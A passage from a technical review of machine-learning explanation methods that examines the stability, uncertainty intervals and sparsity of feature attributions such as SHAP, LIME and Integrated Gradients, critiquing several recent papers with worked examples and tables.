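| SHAP | 0.84 | −0.29 | 0.56 |
| DeepLift | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
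| Random scores | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Random scores drifted less than all three real methods on the EEG and electricity data. The negative value for SHAP is impossible for a distance and would give an ERI of 1.41, above the maximum of 1, so that entry must be an error or come from a different measure. The index did separate random scores from the real methods when the researchers added noise to the inputs: on the EEG data, random scores had a drift of 7.07, compared with about 1 for the other three. The main results table leaves out the component for distribution shift.

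A more basic objection is that the index rewards explanations for ignoring the input. In the test that included a constant attribution, Sengupta and colleagues also measured consistency over time. The last column gives the variance explained by each attribution's top-ranked features:

| Attribution | ERI over time | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Based only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
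| Average attribution, repeated for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The most useful attribution had the lowest ERI. MCIR, the paper's own dependence-based method, has zero drift by construction on every tabulated component, so its perfect scores are not evidence that it works.

Sengupta and colleagues accept that a constant explanation is useless and recommend combining the ERI with a test of usefulness, but they still regard reliability, as the ERI measures it, as necessary for a good explanation. The example of f(x) = x₁ + x₂ with swapped ranges suggests that it is not necessary, because the average SHAP attribution moves by √2, giving an ERI of 0.41, even though every attribution is exactly right. Sengupta and colleagues intend the index for small shifts, but the formula does not include the size of the shift, so a low ERI could mean an erratic method or a large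 change in the data. The ERI also depends on the units of the attributions, and dividing the same attributions by 100 raises it to 0.99.

### Intervals around an attribution

An analyst can report a range for each attribution instead of reducing instability to one score. A common way is to resample the training data, refit the model many times and see how much the attribution scores vary. The scores can vary a lot. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) found that, in an ensemble trained on resampled data from the Framingham heart study, SHAP ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important predictors in one member and near the bottom in others.

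Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, build a feature ranking from such refits. They draw a bootstrap sample, which picks rows at random with replacement, fit a model and compute SHAP scores for the rows left out. The sum of a feature's absolute scores is its importance in that run. After many runs, the feature gets the score

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) m²/s

where P₀ is the share of runs in which its importance is zero, m is the median of the nonzero values, and s is the standard deviation over all runs. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50 if it is never zero. One with a median of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 64, so the steadier feature ranks higher despite its smaller effect.

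The test of RoSHAP used artificial data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, ten of which carried information. With 1,000 refits, RoSHAP ranked eight of the ten in its top 12 and the lowest of the ten 85th. With ten refits, it also ranked eight in the top 12, but the lowest was 317th. A single SHAP run gave the strongest of the ten features a score of zero. LIME did much better than the single SHAP run, ranking six of the ten among its top seven.

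To reduce the number of refits, Xiang and colleagues prove that a feature's total importance is approximately normally distributed, so its mean and standard deviation describe it fully. The proof assumes that scores for different rows are independent, which is doubtful because all the scores in a run come from the same fitted model. If that model happens to rely on one of two similar features, it will do so for many rows. The approximation also requires that the variance not come mainly from a few rows. It failed on leukaemia data with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements, where Xiang and colleagues estimated the distributions directly from 500 refits.

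*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) derives SHAP intervals from a single trained model, without refitting. It then checks whether wider intervals go with greater variation when the model is retrained on bootstrap samples.

Refits can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, look for an interval that contains the explanation of the best possible model with 95% probability. Their test used 100 training examples and three features, two of them with a correlation of 0.99. They compared simple refitting with three methods of their own:

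| Method | How it forms the interval | Contains the true value | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple refitting | Variation across refitted models | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | Range over all models with nearly the lowest training loss | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | Range over models drawn from the posterior | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | Size of typical errors in simulated data | 96% | 1.05 |

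Simple refitting gave narrow intervals that missed the true value about half the time. Marx and colleagues fitted the models with ridge regression, which penalises large weights and tends to split credit between two nearly identical features. The error is much the same in every refit, so the variation between refits does not show it.

The conformal method estimates such mistakes by simulation. It draws a model from a prior distribution, treats that model as the truth and uses it to label the real inputs. It then trains an ordinary model on those labels and records how far the trained model's explanation is from the true one. After many repetitions, it finds the distance that about 95% of the recorded errors fall within, and extends the interval that far on each side of the explanation from the real data. The method depends on a prior, but when the prior had the wrong mean, conformal intervals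 still contained the true value 99% of the time, compared with 75% for Bayesian intervals.

The appropriate interval depends on the question. Marx and colleagues want to know what generated the data, for example which genes predict a disease. If an auditor is examining a decision made by a lender's deployed model, variation across models the lender never used is irrelevant.

All these refits and simulations also use inputs from the training distribution P, so a narrow interval shows little about how the scores will change once developers retrain on data from Q. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) comes closer to the problem of shift. It specifies a set of plausible reference distributions and finds the highest and lowest SHAP score each feature can have across them. In the model 2x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1, if the reference mean of x₁ could be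 anywhere from 0 to 1, the first feature's score could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and more refits would not narrow that range.

### When an explanation should change

Whether an attribution ought to change depends on what has happened to the model, the input and the reference:

| What happened | Should the attribution for a given input change? |
|---|---|
| Other people's inputs shifted, but the model and reference stayed the same | No |
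| The relation of inputs to labels changed, but nobody retrained the model | No |
| The analyst updated the reference | Usually, because the comparison is different |
| Developers retrained the model, and it behaves as before on this input and its altered copies | No |
| Developers retrained the model, and it now uses the features differently | Yes |

Distinguishing the last two cases requires comparing the models themselves. For 45 pairs of models, *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) subtracts the old model's attribution from the new one's and checks whether the difference matches the change in output. When the kernel of a support vector classifier was changed, which alters the shape of the boundaries it can draw, the size of the attribution change correlated at 0.998 with the size of the output change across breast-cancer cases. When only the search algorithm of a nearest-neighbour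 classifier was changed, the top ten features stayed the same.

The correct attribution can change even when the model's output does not. Suppose a concept shift leads developers to replace 2x₁ + x₂ with x₁ + 2x₂. At x = (1, 1, 1) both models output 3, but with reference means of zero the correct attribution changes from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0). Hemmat and Fatemi's check that the attribution changes add up to the output change would pass, since the sum and the output change are both zero. It would also pass if the analyst had kept the old attribution.

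Testing the old attribution on the new model does show that it is unfaithful. Removing the features one at a time lowers the new model's output by 1, 2 and 0. The old attribution predicts drops of 2, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is 2/3, while the new attribution's is 0. If an analyst kept the old scores, the explanation would be perfectly stable but would rank the wrong feature first.

Ozechi ran a similar test on the card transactions with retrained detectors. Explanations from the old detector still identified features that mattered to the new one, but they were consistently less faithful than fresh explanations. The gap stayed about the same from one period to the next, which suggests it came mainly from replacing the model rather than from how far the data had drifted.

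## Sparsity and how it is compared across methods

A feature attribution is sparse if a few features account for most of its total absolute score. An analyst can compute sparsity from the attribution scores without running the model, so sparsity cannot show whether the top features affect the model's output.

### Sparse explanations, sparse models and simple explanations

A sparse model has few non-zero weights or uses few inputs, but its explanations need not be sparse. The model 2x₁ + x₂ uses two of its three features. At x = (1, 1, 1), with reference means of (1, 0, 0), SHAP gives the attribution (0, 1, 0), which has one non-zero score. If the reference means are instead zero and the third feature always equals the second, SHAP with conditional removal gives (2, ½, ½), which has three non-zero scores.

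Weight sparsity and attribution sparsity are closely linked in one-layer models. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, show that the Integrated Gradients score of feature i in these models is proportional to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so a weight of zero gives a score of zero. They trained models with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, and measured attribution sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 for evenly spread scores and close to 1 for concentrated ones. The penalty raised the index by 0.15 and 0.06 for logistic regressions on two tabular datasets. For deep networks on three image datasets, it raised the index by only 0.004 to 0.022, much less than adversarial training did. Each pixel in a deep network affects the output through many weights, so many weights can be zero without disconnecting any pixel from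 the output.

Removing weights after training has a similarly weak effect on the sparsity of attribution maps. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) removed up to 70% of the weights of an image classifier and retrained it, which left its accuracy between 83% and 86%. The Gini index of its gradient maps peaked when about 10% of the weights were gone, and the index of its Integrated Gradients maps peaked at about 20%. Suwal and colleagues say in one place that the index then plateaued and in another that it dropped, but either way, removing many more weights did not make the maps much sparser.

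Bhatt and colleagues want low complexity because an explanation that uses every feature may be too hard to understand, even if it is faithful. But the number of features is only a rough guide to difficulty, and a sparse explanation can still be hard to understand. A person can recognize the outline of a dog at a glance, although it covers thousands of pixels, but may be unable to interpret fifty scattered ones.

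### Four measures

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of non-zero scores. A score of 0.001 counts the same as a score of 2, so the measure is useful mainly for methods that set some scores to exactly zero.

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, takes account of the sizes. Sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest and write |φ|₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest. Then

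G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (|φ|₍ₖ₎ / Σⱼ|φⱼ|) × (d − k + ½)/d

For (2, 1, 0), the sorted scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their shares of the total are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The sum is (1/3)(1.5/3) + (2/3)(0.5/3) = 5/18, so G = 4/9.

Bhatt and colleagues use entropy. They turn the scores into shares, pᵢ = |φᵢ|/Σⱼ|φⱼ|, and define complexity as

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Low entropy H means a sparse attribution. For the attribution (2, 1, 0), H is 0.64 nats, the unit of entropy computed with natural logarithms. The quantity e^H is the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy, here 1.9.

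Effective complexity, from *On Quantitative Aspects of Model Interpretability* by Nguyen and Martínez (2020), also involves the model. Let T_k be the k features with the largest absolute scores. Effective complexity is the smallest k for which these features nearly determine the output:

k* = min{k : E[ℓ(f(x), f(x with the features outside T_k replaced))] < ε}

Here ℓ is a loss, ε is a tolerance that the analyst chooses, and the average runs over the replacement values. The Quantus software library uses the same name for a simpler measure, the number of scores whose absolute value exceeds a threshold.

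The table applies the four measures to the model 2x₁ + x₂ at x = (1, 1, 1). Effective complexity uses squared loss, a tolerance of 0.5 and replacement values equal to the reference means, which are zero except in the second row.

| Attribution | Non-zero scores | Gini index | Entropy (nats) | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0), reference means (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
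| B = (3, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| D = (1.4, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 2 |

The first two rows differ only in the reference distribution R, yet the Gini index rises from 4/9 to 2/3 and the entropy falls to zero. Two analysts therefore need the same reference to compare the sparsity of their explanations.

B is sparser than A by the first three measures, although A predicts the effect of every removal exactly and B does not. Only the fourth measure, effective complexity, reflects B's inaccuracy. Keeping only B's top feature gives an output of 2 instead of 3, and B provides no basis for choosing the next feature because it assigns zero to both of the others.

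### What the Gini index guarantees

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2009) sets six conditions for a good sparsity measure. The Gini index is one of only two common measures that meet all six. The table applies each condition to the vector (2, 1, 0), which has a Gini index of 0.44 and an entropy of 0.64 before any change.

| Condition | Change to the scores | Sparsity should | New Gini index | New entropy |
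|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move 0.2 from the largest to the next: (1.8, 1.2, 0) | Fall | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Scaling | Double every score: (4, 2, 0) | Stay the same | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Rising Tide | Add 1 to every score: (3, 2, 1) | Fall | 0.22 | 1.01 |
| Cloning | Repeat the whole vector: (2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0) | Stay the same | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Bill Gates | Make one score very large: (10, 1, 0) | Rise | 0.61 | 0.30 |
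| Babies | Add a zero: (2, 1, 0, 0) | Rise | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Entropy fails Cloning, because the repeated vector counts as less sparse, and Babies, because an extra zero makes no difference.

The Babies condition may not suit a measure of explanations. If a bank adds a column that its model ignores, the Gini index of a customer's explanation rises, but the explanation is no easier to read. The highest possible Gini index, reached when only one feature has a non-zero score, is 1 − 1/d for d features. This is 0.67 for three features, 0.89 for nine and almost 1 for an image. A Gini index of 0.67 is therefore the maximum for one dataset but unremarkable for another. Dividing by 1 − 1/d makes the maximum 1 for every dataset, but the result no longer meets the Cloning condition.

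### Sparse by construction

Some methods are sparse because the user limits the number of features. If LIME is limited to K of d features, its explanations have at most K non-zero scores and a Gini index of at least 1 − K/d. With K = 6 and d = 100, the index is at least 0.94 for every model and input. Keeping only the top K features of any other attribution has the same effect.

SHAP and gradients have no such limit. With independent removal, SHAP gives a score of exactly zero to every feature the model ignores, but most complex models use nearly all their features a little. When there are many features, the absolute values of random scores from a normal distribution have a Gini index of about 0.41. This is a useful baseline for judging whether a dense method concentrates its scores at all.

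Setting small scores to zero can make a dense attribution look very sparse. Suppose 5 of 100 features share 60% of the total equally and the other 95 share the rest equally. The Gini index is 0.55, and the entropy is the same as for about 32 equal features. Dropping every score below 1% of the total raises the Gini index to 0.95 and leaves 5 features, but it discards 40% of the attribution, so the scores no longer add up to the change in output. A penalty on the size of the coefficients, which some versions of LIME use, shrinks the large scores as well. For example, lowering each non-zero score in (2, 1, 0) by 0.5 gives (1.5, 0.5, 0). This raises the Gini index from 0.44 to 0.50 and infidelity, measured with single-feature removals, from 0 to 0.17.

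Sparsity also depends on what is being scored. A pixel-level map of a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 scores, but LIME usually scores patches, of which there may be 196. If a map has one bright pixel in every patch, all equally bright, its Gini index is 0.996 over pixels and 0 over patches. Tabular data raise the same issue when software turns each category into its own column. Chalasani and colleagues used a mushroom dataset whose 22 categorical features become 120 columns, only 22 of which are non-zero for any mushroom. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives the other 98 columns a score of zero, so the Gini index is at least 0.82 whatever the model has learned. Chalasani and colleagues therefore reported improvements over an ordinary model instead of raw values.

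Correlated features usually make an attribution less sparse. Suppose the dataset contains two identical features, x₁ and x₁′, and the model computes x₁ + x₁′ + x₂ instead of 2x₁ + x₂. Its outputs on real data are the same, but the attribution, including one feature that neither version uses, changes from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 0), and the Gini index falls from 0.44 to 0.25. Conditional removal also spreads credit to features that the model does not use, as in the attribution (2, ½, ½), which has a Gini index of 0.33. A method that limits the number of features might keep only one of the copies, so the attribution looks sparser, but the choice of copy is arbitrary.

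### A benchmark on tabular data

Sithakoul and colleagues measured the Gini index and entropy in their 2024 benchmark. The table shows their results for the diamond-price network, which uses nine features.

| Method | Gini index (high is sparse) | Complexity (low is sparse) | Equivalent number of equal features | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.081 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
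| DeepLift | 0.48 | 0.194 | 5.7 | 0.78 |
| SHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 0.48 | 0.194 | 5.7 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.197 | 5.9 | 0.84 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.204 | 6.3 | 0.30 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.44 | 0.205 | 6.3 | 0.77 |

The complexity values are too low to be plain entropies of scores with these Gini indices. They fit if the software divides the entropy by the number of features, so they are multiplied by nine, the number of features, before being converted for the fourth column.

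LIME spread its scores over the equivalent of about two features, and the other methods over about six. Sithakoul and colleagues expected this because LIME fits a sparse linear model. LIME's faithfulness correlation was lower than SHAP's, but dense explanations are not necessarily faithful, as the plain gradient shows.

SHAP's sparsity also depended on the model being explained. When boosted decision trees replaced the network, SHAP's Gini index rose from 0.48 to 0.61, while LIME's stayed at 0.79. SHAP's sparsity thus reflects differences between models that LIME's built-in sparsity can hide.

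Across all the datasets, LIME was the sparsest method for neural networks in 73% of cases by the Gini index and in 62% by entropy. DeepLift was the sparsest in 22% by the Gini index and in 35% by entropy. The sparsest method must therefore have differed between the two measures on at least 11% of the datasets.

### When the Gini index and entropy disagree

Entropy and the Gini index can rank two attributions in opposite orders because they weigh small scores differently. Suppose one attribution over ten features gives four of them a score of 1 and the rest 0, while another gives one feature a score of 19 and the other nine a score of 1 each. The first is sparser by the Gini index (0.60 against 0.58, where higher means sparser), but the second is sparser by entropy (1.33 against 1.39, where lower means sparser).

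In November 2026, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reported such a disagreement on six image classifiers. Its new method, ERIG, had the lowest entropy on all six. On five of them, IDGI, an earlier method that weights each pixel by its squared gradient, scored better on the Gini index. The table shows the results for one classifier, ResNet101. The paper divides the entropy by its maximum, so 1 means perfectly even scores. Overlap compares the brightest parts of each map with a mask of the object.

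| Method | Normalised entropy (low is sparse) | Gini index (high is sparse) | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.8910 | 0.835 | 0.021 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.9980 | 0.804 | 0.045 |
| ERIG | 0.8748 | 0.747 | 0.162 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.9978 | 0.730 | 0.064 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.9976 | 0.699 | 0.078 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.9968 | 0.600 | 0.129 |

According to the paper, IDGI concentrates attribution in a few isolated, extremely large values, which raise the Gini index, while ERIG has no such spikes but has low background values, which lower the entropy.

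That cannot be the whole explanation, because the two columns are calculated from different numbers. The entropy comes from a greyscale picture of each map, and the Gini index comes from a separate visualisation. For Integrated Gradients, the normalised entropy of 0.9976 is only 0.026 nats below the maximum for 50,176 pixels. Scores with entropy that high cannot have a Gini index above about 0.13, but the table gives 0.699. One possible cause is that a greyscale picture of positive and negative scores shows zero as mid-grey, so irrelevant pixels receive a large share of the total.

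Rescaling scores for display can also increase their measured sparsity. The scores (1.01, 1, 1) have a Gini index of 0.002. If the software subtracts the lowest score before drawing the map, the scores become (0.01, 0, 0), with a Gini index of 0.67. This matters for ERIG because its weights are designed to stay close to uniform unless the gradients are large. Analysts should measure sparsity on the raw scores.

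Neither the Gini index nor entropy depends on where the scores are. As the paper points out, shuffling a map's pixels would leave both unchanged. The paper uses the overlap column to argue that IDGI's mass lies on noise, but overlap also penalises sparsity itself. A map with a hundred bright pixels, all of them on the dog, would score low because it covers very little of the dog. IDGI and ERIG were almost equal on the insertion test of faithfulness, at 0.492 and 0.489.

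### Explanation size distorts faithfulness scores

Removing more features usually lowers a model's output further, whichever method chose them. In the running example, removing the top feature of attribution A lowers the output by 2, and removing the top two lowers it by 3. Sufficiency also improves, because keeping the top two features preserves the whole output, while keeping only the top one lowers it by 1. In a model where adding features never lowers the output, selecting every feature gives the best possible score on both metrics. The least sparse method therefore has an advantage if each method chooses its own number of features.

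Evaluators can avoid this by removing the same number of features for every method, but the result may depend on the number chosen. Zheng and colleagues consider this a neglected problem, because nobody knows in advance how many features a true explanation contains. They therefore scored every explanation at 19 sizes, from 5% to 95% of the input.

Their tests with added noise show why using a single size is risky. On SmoothGrad-Squared explanations of a CIFAR-100 classifier, the plain removal metric's correlation averaged −0.36 across the sizes (−1 is perfect), with a standard deviation of 0.37, so it worked much better at some sizes than at others. F-Fidelity's correlation hardly varied. On time series from a boiler, the plain metric and ROAR could not rank the explanations at some sizes because they gave them all the same score.

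Many evaluations reduce the curve to the area under it. For the plain metric, ranking explanations by this area gave a correlation of −0.68, nearly twice as strong as the average correlation at individual sizes. The area is a steadier summary, but it may not show the sizes at which a metric fails.

A curve over many explanation sizes is also unfair to sparse methods. If LIME gives non-zero scores to only 6 of 100 features, it does not rank the other 94, so beyond the sixth feature the curve depends on how the software orders ties. A fair comparison stops at the size of the sparsest explanation or averages over random orderings of the tied features.

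### Estimating the size of the true explanation

Zheng and colleagues also use the curve to estimate how many features matter. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The features fall into tiers of influence, and the sizes of the tiers are the same for every input.
2. The probability of a correct prediction depends only on how many features of each tier remain, and a feature from a higher tier outweighs any number from lower ones.
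3. The fine-tuned model handles inputs with up to a fraction β of the features missing.
4. The explanation ranks the features correctly, by their Shapley values.

Let c₁ be the size of the top tier, s the number of features the evaluator selects, and α the fraction of these that the test removes before the cap applies. The theorem states that the expected fall in accuracy does not decrease as s grows to c₁, and does not increase with s once s exceeds both c₁ and βd/α.

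Suppose there are 100 features, 25 of which matter, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.5. The test removes half the selected features, but never more than 10.

| Features selected | Features removed | Expected number from the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

The score rises until the cap takes effect at 20 and stays level until 25, which is the size of the true explanation. It then falls because unimportant features dilute the selection.

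If only 10 features mattered, the curve would level off at 10 and start to fall at 20, where the cap takes effect. A single curve therefore does not show which end of the level stretch is the true size. Repeating the test with other values of β does, because only the end set by the cap moves.

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits, which they resized to fill 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the image. The curves had level stretches that matched these sizes, but they bent smoothly rather than sharply. They attribute the smooth bends to differences in importance among the pixels within a digit. In a photograph, importance may fall off gradually from an animal's face to its background, so there may be no single size to find. The estimate also relies on a correct ranking, so it cannot independently check whether an explanation is right.

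### Sparsity on shifted data

A covariate shift can make the explanations of a fixed model either more or less sparse. With reference means of zero, the model 2x₁ + x₂ has the attribution (2, 1, 0) at x = (1, 1, 1). If x₁ rises to 5, the attribution becomes (10, 1, 0) and the Gini index rises from 0.44 to 0.61. If x₂ rises to 2 instead, the attribution becomes (2, 2, 0) and the index falls to 0.33. Updating the reference can undo the effect. With a new reference mean of 4 for x₁, the attribution at x₁ = 5 is (2, 1, 0) again.

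Images with plain backgrounds are especially prone to such changes. Most pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each a score of zero. Chalasani and colleagues note that even ordinary models produce sparse attributions on such data. If a new camera adds faint noise to the background, those pixels can receive non-zero scores, and the attribution becomes less sparse even if the model still relies mainly on the digit.

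Little direct evidence exists on how large these effects are in practice. Sithakoul and colleagues, Suwal and colleagues and the November 2026 study all measured sparsity on test data from the same source as the training data. In Ozechi's study of card fraud, which comes closer to the question, the share of importance held by the top five features barely changed as the transactions drifted. But that is one dataset, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of models or shifts.

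## Can an explanation be faithful, stable and sparse at once?

For some models, an explanation can be faithful, stable and sparse at once. If a linear model computes 2x₁ + x₂ and ignores a third feature, x₃, its gradient is (2, 1, 0) at every input. This gradient describes the model exactly, never changes and gives the unused feature a score of zero. Conflicts arise when a model's output jumps or bends, and when two features carry nearly the same information, so that equally good models can rely on different features.

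### When the output jumps or bends

Suppose a lender's model gives a default risk of 0.1 to applicants who earn at least $40,000 and 0.5 to everyone else. One dollar of income can then change the output by 0.4. Sengupta and colleagues prove that an attribution that tracks such a model cannot be stable at the threshold. They call an attribution locally faithful at x if, for some constant c > 0 and every input x′ near x,

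‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≥ c |f(x) − f(x′)|

The proof is short:

1. Because f jumps at x, some inputs arbitrarily close to x have outputs that differ from f(x) by at least a fixed amount η.
2. By local faithfulness, their attributions differ from φ(x) by at least cη.
3. Stability requires this difference to shrink to zero as the inputs approach x, and it does not.

SHAP satisfies the condition whenever the reference is fixed, because efficiency makes its scores sum to the output minus a constant. With three features, c is 1/√3, so the lender's SHAP scores must move by at least 0.23 at the threshold. Gradient-based methods do not satisfy the condition here. The gradient of the lender's model is zero on both sides of $40,000, so the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients both give income a score of zero. (Integrated Gradients satisfies efficiency only if the output does not jump along its path.) These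 scores are stable but wrongly imply that income is irrelevant. Failing the condition does not always mean that an attribution is wrong, however. For a linear model, the plain gradient also stays the same while the output changes, but it is exactly right. Sengupta and colleagues stress that the theorem applies only where the model jumps, and suggest smoothing the model or measuring stability away from the jumps.

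A bend in the output causes a milder version of the same conflict, which the infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues can quantify. Take two inputs x and x′ and apply the same random perturbation I to both. Write Δ(x) for the resulting change in output, f(x) − f(x − I). If the two attributions differ by at most s, the triangle inequality gives

√INFD(x) + √INFD(x′) ≥ √E[(Δ(x) − Δ(x′))²] − s √E‖I‖²

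At least one of the two terms on the left must be at least half the right-hand side. The worst-case infidelity is therefore high if the model responds very differently at the two inputs but the attribution hardly changes.

For the function max(0, x), a small step of size η changes the output by 0 on the left of zero and by η on the right. If the attribution changes by s between the two sides, the larger of the two errors in predicting these changes is at least (1 − s)η/2. An attribution of ½ on both sides is perfectly stable but has an error of η/2 on each. To be exact on both sides, the attribution must change by 1, from 0 on the left to 1 on the right.

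Yeh and colleagues nevertheless found that moderate smoothing lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments. The same function shows how. At x = −0.05 the gradient is 0, while SmoothGrad with a noise level of 1 gives 0.48. For perturbations of +1 and −1, the gradient's infidelity is 0.45 and SmoothGrad's is 0.23. For tiny perturbations, the gradient is exact and SmoothGrad is not. Smoothing can therefore reduce faithfulness for small changes to the input while improving it for large ones.

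### Two good models with opposite rankings

When features are correlated, even linear models with nearly equal error can rank them differently. Suppose an outcome equals x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. A model with coefficients (1 + δ, 1 − δ) differs from the best model by δ(x₁ − x₂), which adds 2δ²(1 − ρ) to its mean squared error. With ρ = 0.98, the models 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ and 0.9x₁ + 1.1x₂ each add only 0.0004. They would be hard to distinguish on test data, but the first model ranks x₁ first and the second ranks x₂ first.

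A class of models has the Rashomon property if this can happen for every pair of features in a correlated group: one model scores the first feature higher, and another scores the second higher. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of the features in such a class can have all of the following properties:

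- **Faithful:** the ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model f.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

Here φⱼ(f) is a feature's importance across a dataset, such as its average absolute SHAP score. The full proof is as follows:

1. Take two features j and k in the same correlated group. By the Rashomon property, there is a model f with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and a model f′ with φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′).
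2. By completeness, the ranking puts one of the two above the other. Suppose it puts j above k. (In the other case, swap the roles of f and f′.)
3. By stability, j is also above k in the ranking for f′.
4. Faithfulness to f′ requires k above j, which is a contradiction.

Under this definition of faithfulness, the argument does not need completeness. Faithfulness to f puts j above k, and faithfulness to f′ puts k above j, so a faithful ranking cannot be stable whether or not it allows ties elsewhere. Caraker and colleagues regard a tie as a way to avoid the conflict, which works if faithfulness means only that the ranking never reverses a model's order. Under that weaker definition, the proof needs all three premises, because a ranking that ties j and k reverses no model's order and can be the same for every model.

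The Rashomon property holds whenever the data treat two features symmetrically, because swapping the features inside a model produces another model with the same average loss and the two features' scores swapped. Correlation alone does not guarantee the property. In lending data that Caraker and colleagues examined, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and always ranked higher.

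It is less clear how different two features must be. At a correlation of 0.9 and with true effects that differ by 0.2, one of the paper's experiments gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

Instability also requires something that makes the models differ. XGBoost, a program for boosted decision trees, produced identical rankings for all 50 random seeds when it used every row and column of the same data. Training it on different 80% samples of the rows was enough to make 45 pairs of features unstable. A lender who fixes the seed can therefore still see the ranking change when the data is next updated.

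### How often rankings flip

In a breast-cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 XGBoost models, their order of importance had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Of the dataset's 435 feature pairs, 162 had a flip rate above 10%, partly because each model was explained on a different test set. With a fixed test set, the number fell to 102.

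In a simulation of lending with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and looked at 6,602 rejected applicants. For 43% of them, the main reason for the rejection depended on which model the lender used.

Their broadest evidence is a survey of 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models for each. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The unstable pair could be anywhere in the ranking, so this result does not show that the most important feature changed in 68% of the datasets, although the paper's introduction suggests that it did.

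Caraker and colleagues call the 68% figure conservative because a test with 20 models will miss many pairs whose true flip rate is near 10%. But the more pairs a dataset has, the more likely it is that at least one will exceed the 10% threshold by chance. By the paper's calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% exceeds it 7.5% of the time. Among 20 independent pairs like this, at least one would exceed it 79% of the time. This may partly explain why the instability rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones.

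### How unevenly models split the credit

A flip matters more if the winning feature takes nearly all the credit. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Whichever of two correlated features the first tree uses absorbs most of their shared signal, which leaves little for the other to explain. If T trees each make one split, Caraker and colleagues assume that the first feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the other gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If importance is proportional to the number of splits, dividing one by the other gives an attribution ratio of

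1/(1 − ρ²)

which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The table compares this formula with the ratios of split counts that they measured in XGBoost.

| Correlation ρ | Formula | One-split trees | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The formula gives values that are far too high when correlations are strong. A corrected version, 1/(1 − αρ²), fits the one-split trees better with α at about 0.6. This correction rules out the most striking claim, because it caps the ratio at 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

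For Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, Caraker and colleagues state that the ratio is infinite for any positive correlation. They assume that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. The ratio is infinite when it does, but Lasso often keeps both features in a correlated pair. For example, if the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, the correlation ρ is 0.5 and data are plentiful, a penalty weight of 0.15 (with the penalty added to half the mean squared error) gives both features a coefficient of 0.9, so the ratio is 1. In random forests, where each tree is fitted separately, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

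Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The impossibility theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The boosting ratio depends on nine additional axioms, including the two formulas for split counts. Lean confirms that the ratio follows from those formulas, but not that the formulas describe real boosting software, and the measurements show that they often do not.

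### Averaging over models

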